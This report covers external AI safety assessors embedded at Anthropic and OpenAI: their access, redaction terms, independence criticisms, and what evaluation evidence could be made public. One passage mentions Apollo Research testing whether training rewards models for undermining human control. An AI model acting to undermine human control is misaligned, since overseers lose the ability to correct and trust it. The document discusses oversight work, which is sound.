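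METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Under the terms quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had more control over METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it could redact anything non-public. Even so, METR disagreed with Anthropic in that review. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

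Redactions can still prevent others from checking the work. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic why it had redacted parts of a METR report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially sensitive and declined to provide it, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

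The four assessors in the pilot that OpenAI announced in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months and assessing models throughout training, within agreed limits on access. One of their questions is whether training rewards models for undermining human control. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

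Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, but doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

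That last restriction matters for preservation claims, because an unreleased intermediate checkpoint would presumably count as an internal model. If Transluce found that refusals had dropped to 71% after one stage and then recovered, it might be able to disclose this to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which gets the unredacted report, but not to the public.

Transluce points out that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

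Critics also question whether assessors can be independent of a company that controls their access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be independent of Anthropic, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR itself discloses those ties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose evidence they can't see.

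Some of that evidence could be public without revealing how a developer trains its models. An assessor could publish the refusal rate after each stage, the size of the test, and whether the developer had set a margin beforehand. The assessor could also report how many times the developer ran the training and how many of those runs the developer left out, which nobody can learn by testing the released model.
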